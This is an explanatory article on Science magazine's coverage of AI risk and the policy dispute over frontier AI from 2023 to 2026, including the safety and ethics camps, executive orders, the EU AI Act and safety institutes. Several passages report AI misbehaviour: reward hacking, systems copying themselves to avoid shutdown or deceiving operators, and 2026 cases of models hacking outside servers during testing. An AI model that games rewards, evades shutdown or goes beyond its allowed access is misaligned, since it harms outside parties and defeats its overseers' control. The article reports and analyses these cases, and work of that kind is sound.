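# Science magazine's coverage of AI risk and regulation

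## Science's news section and the record of its AI coverage

*Science* is a weekly journal published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the world's largest general science society. It first appeared in 1880 and became the association's journal in 1900. It has about 130,000 subscribers and an estimated readership of more than 400,000. Scientists know it mainly for its research papers, and its editors accept fewer than 7% of submissions. It also publishes news, editorials and policy articles. In recent years these have covered frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the dispute over how dangerous such models are and how far governments should regulate them. When someone cites *Science* on that dispute, it matters which part of the journal they mean, because each part has different writers and a different purpose.

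### Who writes what

Journalists write the news section. Lila Guterman, a deputy news editor at *Science*, explained how it works in guidelines for freelancers posted on the site of ScienceWriters, a meeting for science journalists. Staff editors and writers produce much of the news, while freelancers write about half of the online-only stories and a quarter of those in the weekly print issue. The section does not accept stories from academic researchers, company representatives and press officers who want to promote their institutions. Freelancers must disclose personal ties to a source, or past work for an institution they plan to write about. Science's *Freelance Journalist* (2023), a job notice from May of that year, repeats these rules almost word for word, so they were current as the dispute over frontier AI grew. The notice also lists quoting women and people of color as a priority.

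Guterman also tells would-be contributors that every story, even one about medicine or business, has some connection to basic research. That probably tilts the AI coverage towards stories centred on a study and away from lobbying or boardroom fights, although the section also covers science policy. Tim Appenzeller, who ran the news department, described its mission in AAAS's *Meet the force for science* as covering science "in an honest and complete way" for scientists and for people who care about science. He was describing an aim, so the quote is not evidence that the AI coverage was complete. The same page gives his title as news editor of "Science News", which is also the name of a separate magazine, founded as an independent nonprofit in 1921. That magazine's AI stories are not evidence about *Science*'s coverage.

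Editorials are a different kind of writing from news. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief, wrote the first editorial of 2026 about AI. *First Editorial of 2026*, a press summary (Phelan, 2026), describes the first editorial of each year as the editor-in-chief's chance to reflect on developments at the *Science* journals. Thorp argued that AI will let scientists do more if they pick the right uses for it. One example was the journal's work with DataSeer to check whether authors had shared their data and code, as its policy requires. The editorial is about AI in scientific publishing, so it is little help in judging even Thorp's own views on catastrophic risk.

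Outside experts write the articles in Policy Forum, the journal's section on science and public policy. Editors work on the articles, and outside reviewers read many of them. *Engaging policy in science writing*, a study by Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts of all 220 Policy Forum articles from 2011 to 2015, notes that AAAS has told authors they may express opinions there if they acknowledge other views. The study sorted the articles by how far each went towards a concrete recommendation. Just under 27% stated a position and specified both the action and who should take it. Almost 33% stated a position but left the actors or the actions vague, and just over 40% took no policy position. The sample predates the dispute over frontier AI, and more than half of it was on medicine, environment and agriculture, so the proportions may be different for articles on AI.

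Two recent articles are examples of the form. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a Policy Forum article by a group of outside academics. A year earlier, *Science* published an article on managing extreme AI risks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote it, described it in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) as a consensus paper by leading experts that calls for strict government regulation. The experts made that call, so it would be wrong to attribute it to *Science* for publishing their argument.

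Research papers report methods and results and go through peer review. Their authors may mention dangers, but the journal sometimes has someone else write about them. In August 2026, for instance, Scientific American covered both a paper in *Science* on phages, viruses that attack bacteria, as a possible treatment for drug-resistant infections and a separate piece in *Science* on the technology's risks.

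An editorial therefore cannot be taken as the news section's view. The news staff did not write it, and they work to different rules. More fundamentally, the news section has no collective view to cite. The subscription agent ABE reproduces a statement in which the journal describes itself as a forum for conflicting points of view. According to the statement, all articles, including news and editorials, are signed and reflect their authors' individual views, which AAAS does not adopt as its own. ABE's copy is undated and second-hand, but it fits the division of labour in Guterman's guidelines. Thorp, as editor-in-chief, may set the tone for the whole journal, but showing this would require evidence from the news stories themselves.

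### Framing and the two camps

Framing is the choice of what a story presents as the problem, its cause, the moral judgement and the remedy. The communication scholar Robert Entman identified these four parts, and Frost and Carter (2020) applied them to news about medical AI in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications*. In the most common kind of story in their sample, roughly, a disease kills many people (the problem), partly because doctors screen for it by slow and subjective methods (the cause). The reporter presents AI screening as good, or at least inevitable (the judgement), and suggests that hospitals should therefore adopt it (the remedy). A reporter can do this without stating an opinion, since on Entman's account a frame comes from what a writer emphasises or leaves out, knowingly or not. Someone working from a summary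 of a news story may therefore see what the reporter emphasised, but cannot tell what the reporter left out.

Stories about frontier AI can differ at the very first step, because the people who worry about AI disagree about what the problem is.

The AI safety camp gives priority to preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, including existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2014, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned of AI that people might be unable to control, as Brookings recounts in *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. By September 2026, researchers' estimates of the odds of catastrophe, often 10% or 20%, had reached an audience of millions, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

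The AI ethics camp prioritizes harms from AI already in use, such as bias, exploitation and concentrated power. Scientific American cited everyday harms of this kind when it called for US rules on AI, warning that poor oversight would lead to more biased systems, wrong information, missed diagnoses and traffic deaths.

### The stories on record

*Science*'s own report on the 2023 pause letter, an open letter asking AI laboratories to temporarily stop training their most powerful models, was not available for this reference. The news stories discussed here are ones that someone outside the journal happened to describe, so they are not a representative sample of the section's coverage. Some of the descriptions come from university press offices, which collect stories that mention their own professors. These stories are more likely to centre on an academic, and the descriptions leave out whoever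 else the reporter interviewed. None of the descriptions mentions a law or a regulator, so they don't show how the news section covered regulation.

The fullest description of *Science*'s AI news coverage concerns a January 2018 article on existential risk research, which predates the present dispute. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom recommended the article in a personal blog post, *Science Magazine on existential risk*, and included a long extract. The article discussed the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, including the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and quoted Tegmark, a physicist. Tegmark argued that people have always let a new technology do its damage before they curb it, developing fire extinguishers after fire had burned cities, and seat belts and airbags after cars had killed people. "When the end of the world is at stake, that is a terrible strategy," Tegmark said.

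That extract contains most of a frame. The problem is a technology whose first great failure might also be its last, the cause is the human habit of learning from mistakes, and the judgement is that scientists have an obligation to get involved. The reporter attributes this judgement to Tegmark. A remedy, more foresight, appears only in Haggstrom's commentary.

The article also included a sceptic, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker. Haggstrom, who had met Pinker at the European Parliament a few months before, dismissed the contribution as recycled one-liners and attributed Pinker's presence to a media logic that requires an opponent. The post does not reproduce what Pinker told *Science*, so readers have only a critic's judgement of it. Still, in 2018 the news section treated catastrophe from AI as a subject of serious research and included a prominent doubter. Haggstrom mentions nobody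 who put present harms first, but this is weak evidence that the article left such people out, since a blogger recommending an article has no reason to list everyone in it.

Much less information is available about Robert F. Service's story on AI and pandemic viruses. MIT News summarized it in a single undated sentence, saying that Service had reported a warning by the MIT professor Kevin Esvelt that AI could help someone with "no science background and evil intentions" obtain a virus able to start a pandemic. This identifies one source and the subject, deliberate misuse of AI, but the story's emphasis is harder to judge. MIT described Esvelt as "sounding the alarm", and it is unclear whether the quoted words about background and intentions are Esvelt's or Service's. An MIT notice would feature Esvelt prominently however much space the story gave his warning.

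In Entman's terms, the notice gives a problem and a cause but no remedy, and its only moral word, "evil", applies to the person who misuses the AI. A full story could just as well have blamed the company that released the chatbot, or suppliers of synthetic DNA that fail to check their orders. Each choice would point to a different kind of regulation, and the notice doesn't indicate which one Service made, if any.

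Other coverage shows what material was available to a reporter on this subject, though it isn't evidence of what Service wrote. In June 2023, Axios' *Another AI threat* described an exercise in which MIT researchers had students test whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave worrying answers within an hour. The researchers wanted outside testing of models before release, the removal of harmful material from training data, and screening of all synthetic DNA. Axios added that designing a virus on a computer is different from making one in a laboratory and releasing it. It also reported that many leaders in the life sciences considered AI threats a distraction from the ordinary failures of the COVID-19 response, such as uneven access to health care and poor distribution of vaccines. Including one of those leaders in Service's story would give readers a very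 different impression from leaving them out. Esvelt returned to the subject in an August 2026 GBH interview, *Human viruses created by AI*, arguing that the AI tools that could improve vaccines could also help people who want to cause a pandemic.

Elizabeth Finkel's *If AI becomes conscious, how will we know?* (2023) is easier to reconstruct because the library database EBSCO holds an abstract of it. UC Irvine's notice of the story (2023) dates it to 22 August. Finkel reported on a group of 19 researchers who wanted a way to assess whether an AI system has phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. They drew 14 criteria from six neuroscience-based theories of human consciousness, then checked the designs of various AI systems, including those behind ChatGPT, against the list. No system at the time met enough of the criteria to count as conscious, though some had individual features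 from the list, such as agency or something like a global workspace, a shared channel through which one part of a system makes information available to the rest.

The researchers' own account agrees with the abstract on the basics. Simon and Long (2023), in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, wrote that Long and Patrick Butlin of Oxford had led the report with 17 co-authors, and that the question can be studied with scientific rigor because the leading theories yield fairly clear indicators to look for in a machine. If theories developed for human brains do not apply to machines, however, a system could satisfy the whole list without having any experience, or fail it and still have some. The abstract acknowledges that relying on human-centred theories is difficult and calls the checklist preliminary, so Finkel very likely reported the caveat, though the abstract gives little indication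 of how much weight it got in the story.

In the available record, Finkel quotes only Megan Peters, a computational neuroscientist at UC Irvine who collaborated on the project. It is unknown whether Finkel also consulted a critic outside the group. The finding is also dated because it concerns the AI systems of 2023. In *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book draft, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes that AI designs are beginning to resemble, in some arguably important respects, those that many consciousness scientists associate with conscious systems. He argues that nobody knows whether such systems are conscious, or will know before companies have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputable.

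The framing of Finkel's story fits awkwardly with the dispute over frontier AI. The problem it describes is a gap in knowledge, and the proposed remedy is a checklist. The moral question comes from Peters, who asked how people should treat an AI given its probability of being conscious. That question concerns what people might owe to machines, whereas the safety and ethics camps both worry about what AI, or the companies that make it, will do to people.

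## The 2023 warnings and the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics

The dispute took its present form in the spring of 2023, when two organizations published warnings about advanced AI ten weeks apart. Several prominent scientists signed both, but the organizations asked for very different things.

### What the two texts asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, became known as the pause letter. This open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce existential risk, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside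 auditors would enforce.

The letter also proposed new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Most of these proposals would appeal even to someone who found the letter's talk of "nonhuman minds" silly. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was not asking to halt all AI research or the use of products already on the market.

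By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The best-known signatories included Elon Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Olle Haggstrom, who had blogged about *Science*'s 2018 article on existential risk, also signed.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* of 30 May 2023 lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Meta's leaders had not signed.

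The statement gives no cause and proposes no measures, so the head of an AI company could sign it and continue training models. The pause letter blamed an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and called for it to stop. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic do not appear on the institute's list of the letter's most prominent signatories, although three DeepMind researchers do.

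In Entman's terms, the letter is a complete frame, while the statement contains only a problem and a judgement about how much it matters. A reporter who treated them as one warning would misrepresent the letter, which does not contain the word "extinction" and begins its four questions to the reader with two about propaganda and jobs.

### Why people signed

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), by two MIT students, examines the views of some early signatories of the pause letter. The students sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe.

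The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, but valued it as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but expected the letter to have an impact because of the famous names on it. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought it gave companies cover to be cautious. James Koppel did fear extinction, and argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

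Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, signed the letter to get regulators' attention. In the interview, he was angriest about the treatment of content moderators in poor countries, who review disturbing material for low pay and without psychological support. This is a typical concern of the ethics camp, whose best-known members rejected the letter.

The study began as a paper for an MIT course and was not peer reviewed. About three-quarters of the people contacted did not take part, and the students deliberately contacted extra signatories at MIT. The results therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the signatories feared extinction, but they do show that a signature is poor evidence of what a particular person believed.

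### The case for putting catastrophe first

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the safety camp's case without assuming that machines would be malicious. Developers train AI systems with a reward signal, a score that stands in for what they want but rarely captures all of it. As Struckman and Kupiec illustrate, an AI told to maximize its score in a racing game might drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course. Training data also never covers every situation a system will meet. Even well-meaning developers may therefore build a system that pursues goals nobody intended.

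This is harmless in a racing game, but Bengio and colleagues worry about systems that are also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, which might copy themselves across computer networks to avoid being shut down. People may also hand over control gradually, without such systems having to seize it, because companies and armies that pay people to check an AI's decisions could lose to rivals that don't. Some of these losses would be irreversible, so Bengio and colleagues argue that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. Yet they cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

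*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) divides the risks into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Only the last requires a machine that acts against its makers' wishes, so much of the safety camp's case would hold even if machines never did so.

Critics have mostly focused on the rogue AI scenario. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that it is possible but consider it extremely unlikely. They argue that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent AI would have good reason to keep humans alive until mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran themselves. Each step towards that kind of economy would also give people a chance to intervene.

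A checkpoint is useful only if people notice it and are willing to stop, and Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt both. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, and competition pushes companies to keep going. Their own proposal is in effect a legally binding checkpoint, with strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. The two groups disagree less here than the titles of their papers suggest. Their main disagreement is whether to write the rules before anyone reaches the checkpoint, and I think the case for writing them early is stronger because legislatures are slow.

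### The case for putting present harms first

The ethics camp focuses on people AI has already hurt. In their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by automated management programs, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They also write that companies build AI systems with artists' and writers' work without paying for it, and that contractors do traumatic work labelling toxic material.

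Bender had a more personal reason to object to the pause letter. Its first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models that Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. The four answered within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of the recommendations, such as watermarking, but finding them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". In the summary that accompanies DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems, and regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. (DAIR is the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Gebru and Hanna work.)

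The two sides disagree as much about what causes the harm as about when it occurs. If the danger is a powerful digital mind, the company that built it can seem like a bystander, or even the only party capable of helping. Hanna and Bender accuse corporate laboratories of using talk of extinction to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and they call the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 "toothless". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter promoted a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

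The accusation of self-interest fits the one-sentence statement better than it fits the pause letter. Three heads of leading laboratories signed the statement, which committed them to nothing. The letter would have stopped those laboratories' most important work and made them liable for harm, and it said that such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". A donor might still have gained from a pause that held back competitors. But a warning can serve someone's interests and still be true, so the ethics camp needs a further argument to show that the warnings are false.

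Richards and colleagues make an argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. Governments pass a limited number of laws, funders have limited money, and people tend to focus on what others focus on, so making extinction a global priority takes attention and resources away from work on surveillance, bias and jobs. Some measures might also conflict directly with that work. For example, restricting the open release of AI models could help prevent an uncontrollable AI but make the industry less transparent and easier to monopolize.

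Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had already rejected this choice. In Michigan Public's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*, an NPR report, he named systemic bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent risks and argued that societies can manage several at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" In his view, it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

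Richards and colleagues respond that attention is finite, and that prioritizing existential risk may impair work on known harms but "the converse is not true". The last claim is weak, because if attention is finite, time given to bias also reduces the time available for catastrophe. The asymmetry holds only if fixing today's problems also prevents tomorrow's. Richards and colleagues believe it does, but the safety camp disputes this for the most capable systems. Hendrycks's answer also has a gap, because societies that can manage several risks may not do so. Whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms is an empirical question, which researchers have since begun to test.

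The camps also overlap more than their dispute suggests. Richards and colleagues noted that leading AI ethicists were missing from both 2023 texts. But FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, issued its own statement calling for policy based on its field's research, and both Gebru and several people who had signed the pause letter signed it. One of them was Andrew Critch, who runs an organization devoted to existential risk. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a blog post by Bengio defending the catastrophic case, acknowledges discrimination and concentrated power as harms that AI is already causing.

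### Both arguments in *Science*

*Science* published both sides of the dispute within a year. On 14 July 2023 it ran *AI safety on whose terms?*, a one-page piece by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They judged the technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and argued for a sociotechnical approach, which examines an AI system together with the companies, institutions and people around it. Data & Society's reading list *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) puts their piece first and stresses its call for company accountability and for including the values of a wider range of people.

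On 20 May 2024, on the eve of an international AI summit in Seoul, *Science* published the article by Bengio and 24 colleagues, which asked for much more, and in much more detail. It called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also called on regulators to protect whistleblowers, require incident reports and give outside auditors deep access to frontier models from the start of development. Under its proposals, developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as aircraft makers do. Governments would be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

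Lazar and Nelson object that a narrow technical field is setting the terms on which everyone else will be safe. They think this happens because people treat AI as engineering separate from the society that uses it, and they want to widen both the research and the group of people who shape it. Bengio and colleagues worry instead that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to control it, because companies are racing and governments are behind. They want more technical research and binding law.

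Even so, the articles overlap. Both cover present and future dangers, and both argue against relying on companies to police themselves. Bengio and colleagues write that the choice between ongoing harms and emerging risks "is not a question of either/or", which is almost exactly Hendrycks's answer, and their research agenda includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect. Philip Torr, a co-author, told the University of Oxford that among the biggest immediate risks was governments and industry using AI to control society, a concern consistent with Lazar and Nelson's argument. But Lazar and Nelson's criticism applies to part of the 2024 article, because most of its research agenda is technical and fairness is one item on a long list.

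Someone who read only one of these articles would get a lopsided idea of what *Science* had published. The two opinion pieces show that the journal did not give its opinion pages to only one camp, but they are too few to show that its editors aimed for balance.

Others tried to close the gap more directly. In November 2023 Lazar helped organize a meeting of safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability, which became the basis for Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms. But suspicion persisted. In Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), groups including the American Civil Liberties Union urged US officials not to let emerging concerns overshadow well-known harms.

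### The dispute in late 2026

By 2026 some of the safety camp's scenarios were no longer hypothetical. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the outlet listed early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models among them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she criticized the pause letter. Within days, Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three other organizations during testing. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases.

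Either camp could cite these incidents as evidence. The models went beyond their assigned tasks, as the safety camp had predicted. The companies had also exposed outsiders to a risky product, something the ethics camp had long wanted them to answer for. The incidents support Hanna and Bender's argument about accountability but weaken their description of language models as enormous Magic 8 Balls with no ability to reason.

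The public argument intensified in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Richards and colleagues had compared such fears to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs any probability, however small. That comparison does not work against someone who thinks the odds are one in ten. The remaining disagreement is about the probability of extinction, which nobody can reliably calculate.

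Days later, ABC7 Los Angeles reported, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Altman agreed that companies should develop AI more slowly than they could. Both men had signed the 2023 statement and were now endorsing something closer to the pause letter, although Altman insisted that pacing did not mean stopping.

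Hubinger's post also revived the old suspicion about motives. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and many people read the post as either a blunder or fear marketing. Axios pointed out that influential figures in AI had been giving similar estimates for years, which makes a stunt timed for the share sale less likely. The companies may still benefit from a reputation for building something terrifyingly powerful.

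In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues recommended "if-then" commitments, under which a company adopts specific safety measures once its AI shows a specific dangerous capability. A hiring tool that turns down Black applicants may never show such a capability, so it may never trigger those measures. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a November paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, extends the ethics camp's criticism to rules of this kind. It argues that the conditions for when companies must act leave out present harms by design, and that the same frameworks influence which tests get built and which research gets funded.

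## Safety institutes, the EU AI Act and US executive action

Governments began to act on the dangers of advanced AI within months of the 2023 warnings. None imposed the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had asked for. The early measures mostly helped officials find out what the largest models could do.

### The Biden order and the first institutes

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a presidential instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress and that the next president can revoke. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered the concerns of both camps, from discrimination in hiring and housing to models that might evade human control by deceiving people.

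The order's main change for frontier AI was to require developers to report to the government, though they did not need permission to release their models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior.

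A model's abilities are hard to predict before training, so the order used computing power as a provisional stand-in for danger. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 calculations per second also had to report them. At that theoretical maximum, such a cluster would perform 10^26 calculations in about 12 days.

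Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as a government body to test advanced AI models and study their risks. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper, gave the mission as minimizing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The planned tests covered help with weapons and cybercrime, harms to society such as biased outputs, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, including whether a model could copy itself or deceive its operators. The institute is not a regulator. It does not certify models as safe or take responsibility for release decisions, and it planned to exchange information with companies voluntarily.

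In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias, one of the ethics camp's main concerns, had been part of the institute's original agenda.

The US institute also dropped "safety" from its name but kept testing models. MediaPost notes in *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* that it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was still the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed on 5 May 2026 to give the center early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit President Trump's priorities.

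### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding legislation that applies to companies offering general-purpose models in the European Union, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, provide information to businesses that build on the models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

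The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain strong cybersecurity. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the European Commission could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

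### The Trump administration's measures

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, the law firm Linklaters reads this as a sign of lighter regulation. The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July, still gave the government a substantial role. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a note from the law firm Skadden, highlights export controls, protection of intellectual property and national security screening.

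In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, after an attempt to override them through Congress had failed. The order (Federal Register, 2025) called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The official argument was that, until a national standard existed, excessive state laws threatened to hold back innovation. A president cannot strike down a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges, for example, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules.

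By the following spring the administration was more worried about what the models could do. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May testing agreements as a sharp change from innovation without guardrails. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

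The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process that measures their abilities in cyberattack and defense. A model would therefore not be covered if its only unusual danger was that it could help someone make a biological virus. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing or approval system.

Biden's order had a public threshold and compulsory reports, whereas Trump's has a secret threshold and optional participation. Officials could learn more under Trump's order, because participating companies hand over the model itself and not just their own account of the tests, but the public learns less. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know its details. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked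 Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's new term for AI, came on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its frontier models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed.

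The accord creates no legal duties but leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by the same date.

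### Evidence and the risk of waiting

No *Science* news story on any of these measures was available to consult, though the news section may have covered them. The journal published at least two opinion pieces on the subject.

The Policy Forum article by Bommasani and 19 colleagues appeared on 31 July 2025, about six months after Trump revoked the Biden order. Its main claim is that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should produce more evidence. Producing more evidence matters because people can use the demand for it to delay regulation. The article's example is tobacco companies, which used inconclusive studies to hold off rules on smoking.

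Bommasani and colleagues want officials to look at marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines. They use an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio to sort risks by the strength of the evidence. Scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations are already causing harm. There is only partial evidence for AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, large-scale job disruption, and loss of control, and experts' predictions about these risks differ widely.

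The better-documented list consists mostly of harms that concern the ethics camp, while the other list includes most of what the safety camp fears. A government that acted only on established harms would therefore side with the ethics camp without having decided to. Bommasani and colleagues avoid this by asking for policies that would produce evidence about the risks on the second list. They want companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public, and governments to encourage testing before release and track harms afterwards. They also propose legal protection for outside researchers, who can lose access to a model or face legal action for deliberately getting around its safeguards, even to study them.

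For a test to be useful, the article says, outside evaluators should disclose whether the developer paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish unfavorable results. The June 2026 framework falls short because it allows nondisclosure requirements and a classified process. It may produce good evidence for the government, but the article argues that journalists, academics and citizens are often the ones who discover harms to society.

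The most serious objection is that some evidence arrives too late, as Max Tegmark warned in *Science* in 2018. Bommasani and colleagues also leave to future work the question of how much evidence should trigger which response, although legislators would need that answer most.

They answer that gathering evidence is itself a form of action, and that a government can begin before anyone has settled how large the risk is. They also favor if-then protocols for governments, much like the if-then commitments that Bengio and colleagues recommended for companies. People who disagree about whether a danger will arrive in two years or twenty can still agree on what to do when it does. This approach is good for dangers that show up in tests, but weaker for a model that behaves well until it is in a position to do damage.

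The events of 2026 support part of the argument, since evidence influenced policy before a catastrophe. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, and Mascellino points out that the accord's wording on unintended hacking followed those disclosures. But the accord was voluntary, so officials still depend heavily on companies' willingness to report their own failures.

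### Nelson on the "mirage" of deregulation

Alondra Nelson, one of the 20 authors, returned to the subject alone six months later in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, an editorial dated 15 January (Nelson, 2026). She argued that the usual description of Trump's AI policy is misleading. She accepted that the administration had rescinded Biden-era AI policies but disputed that the government had therefore stepped back. An abstract of the editorial describes what replaced formal rules as a form of "hyper-regulation" by executive discretion.

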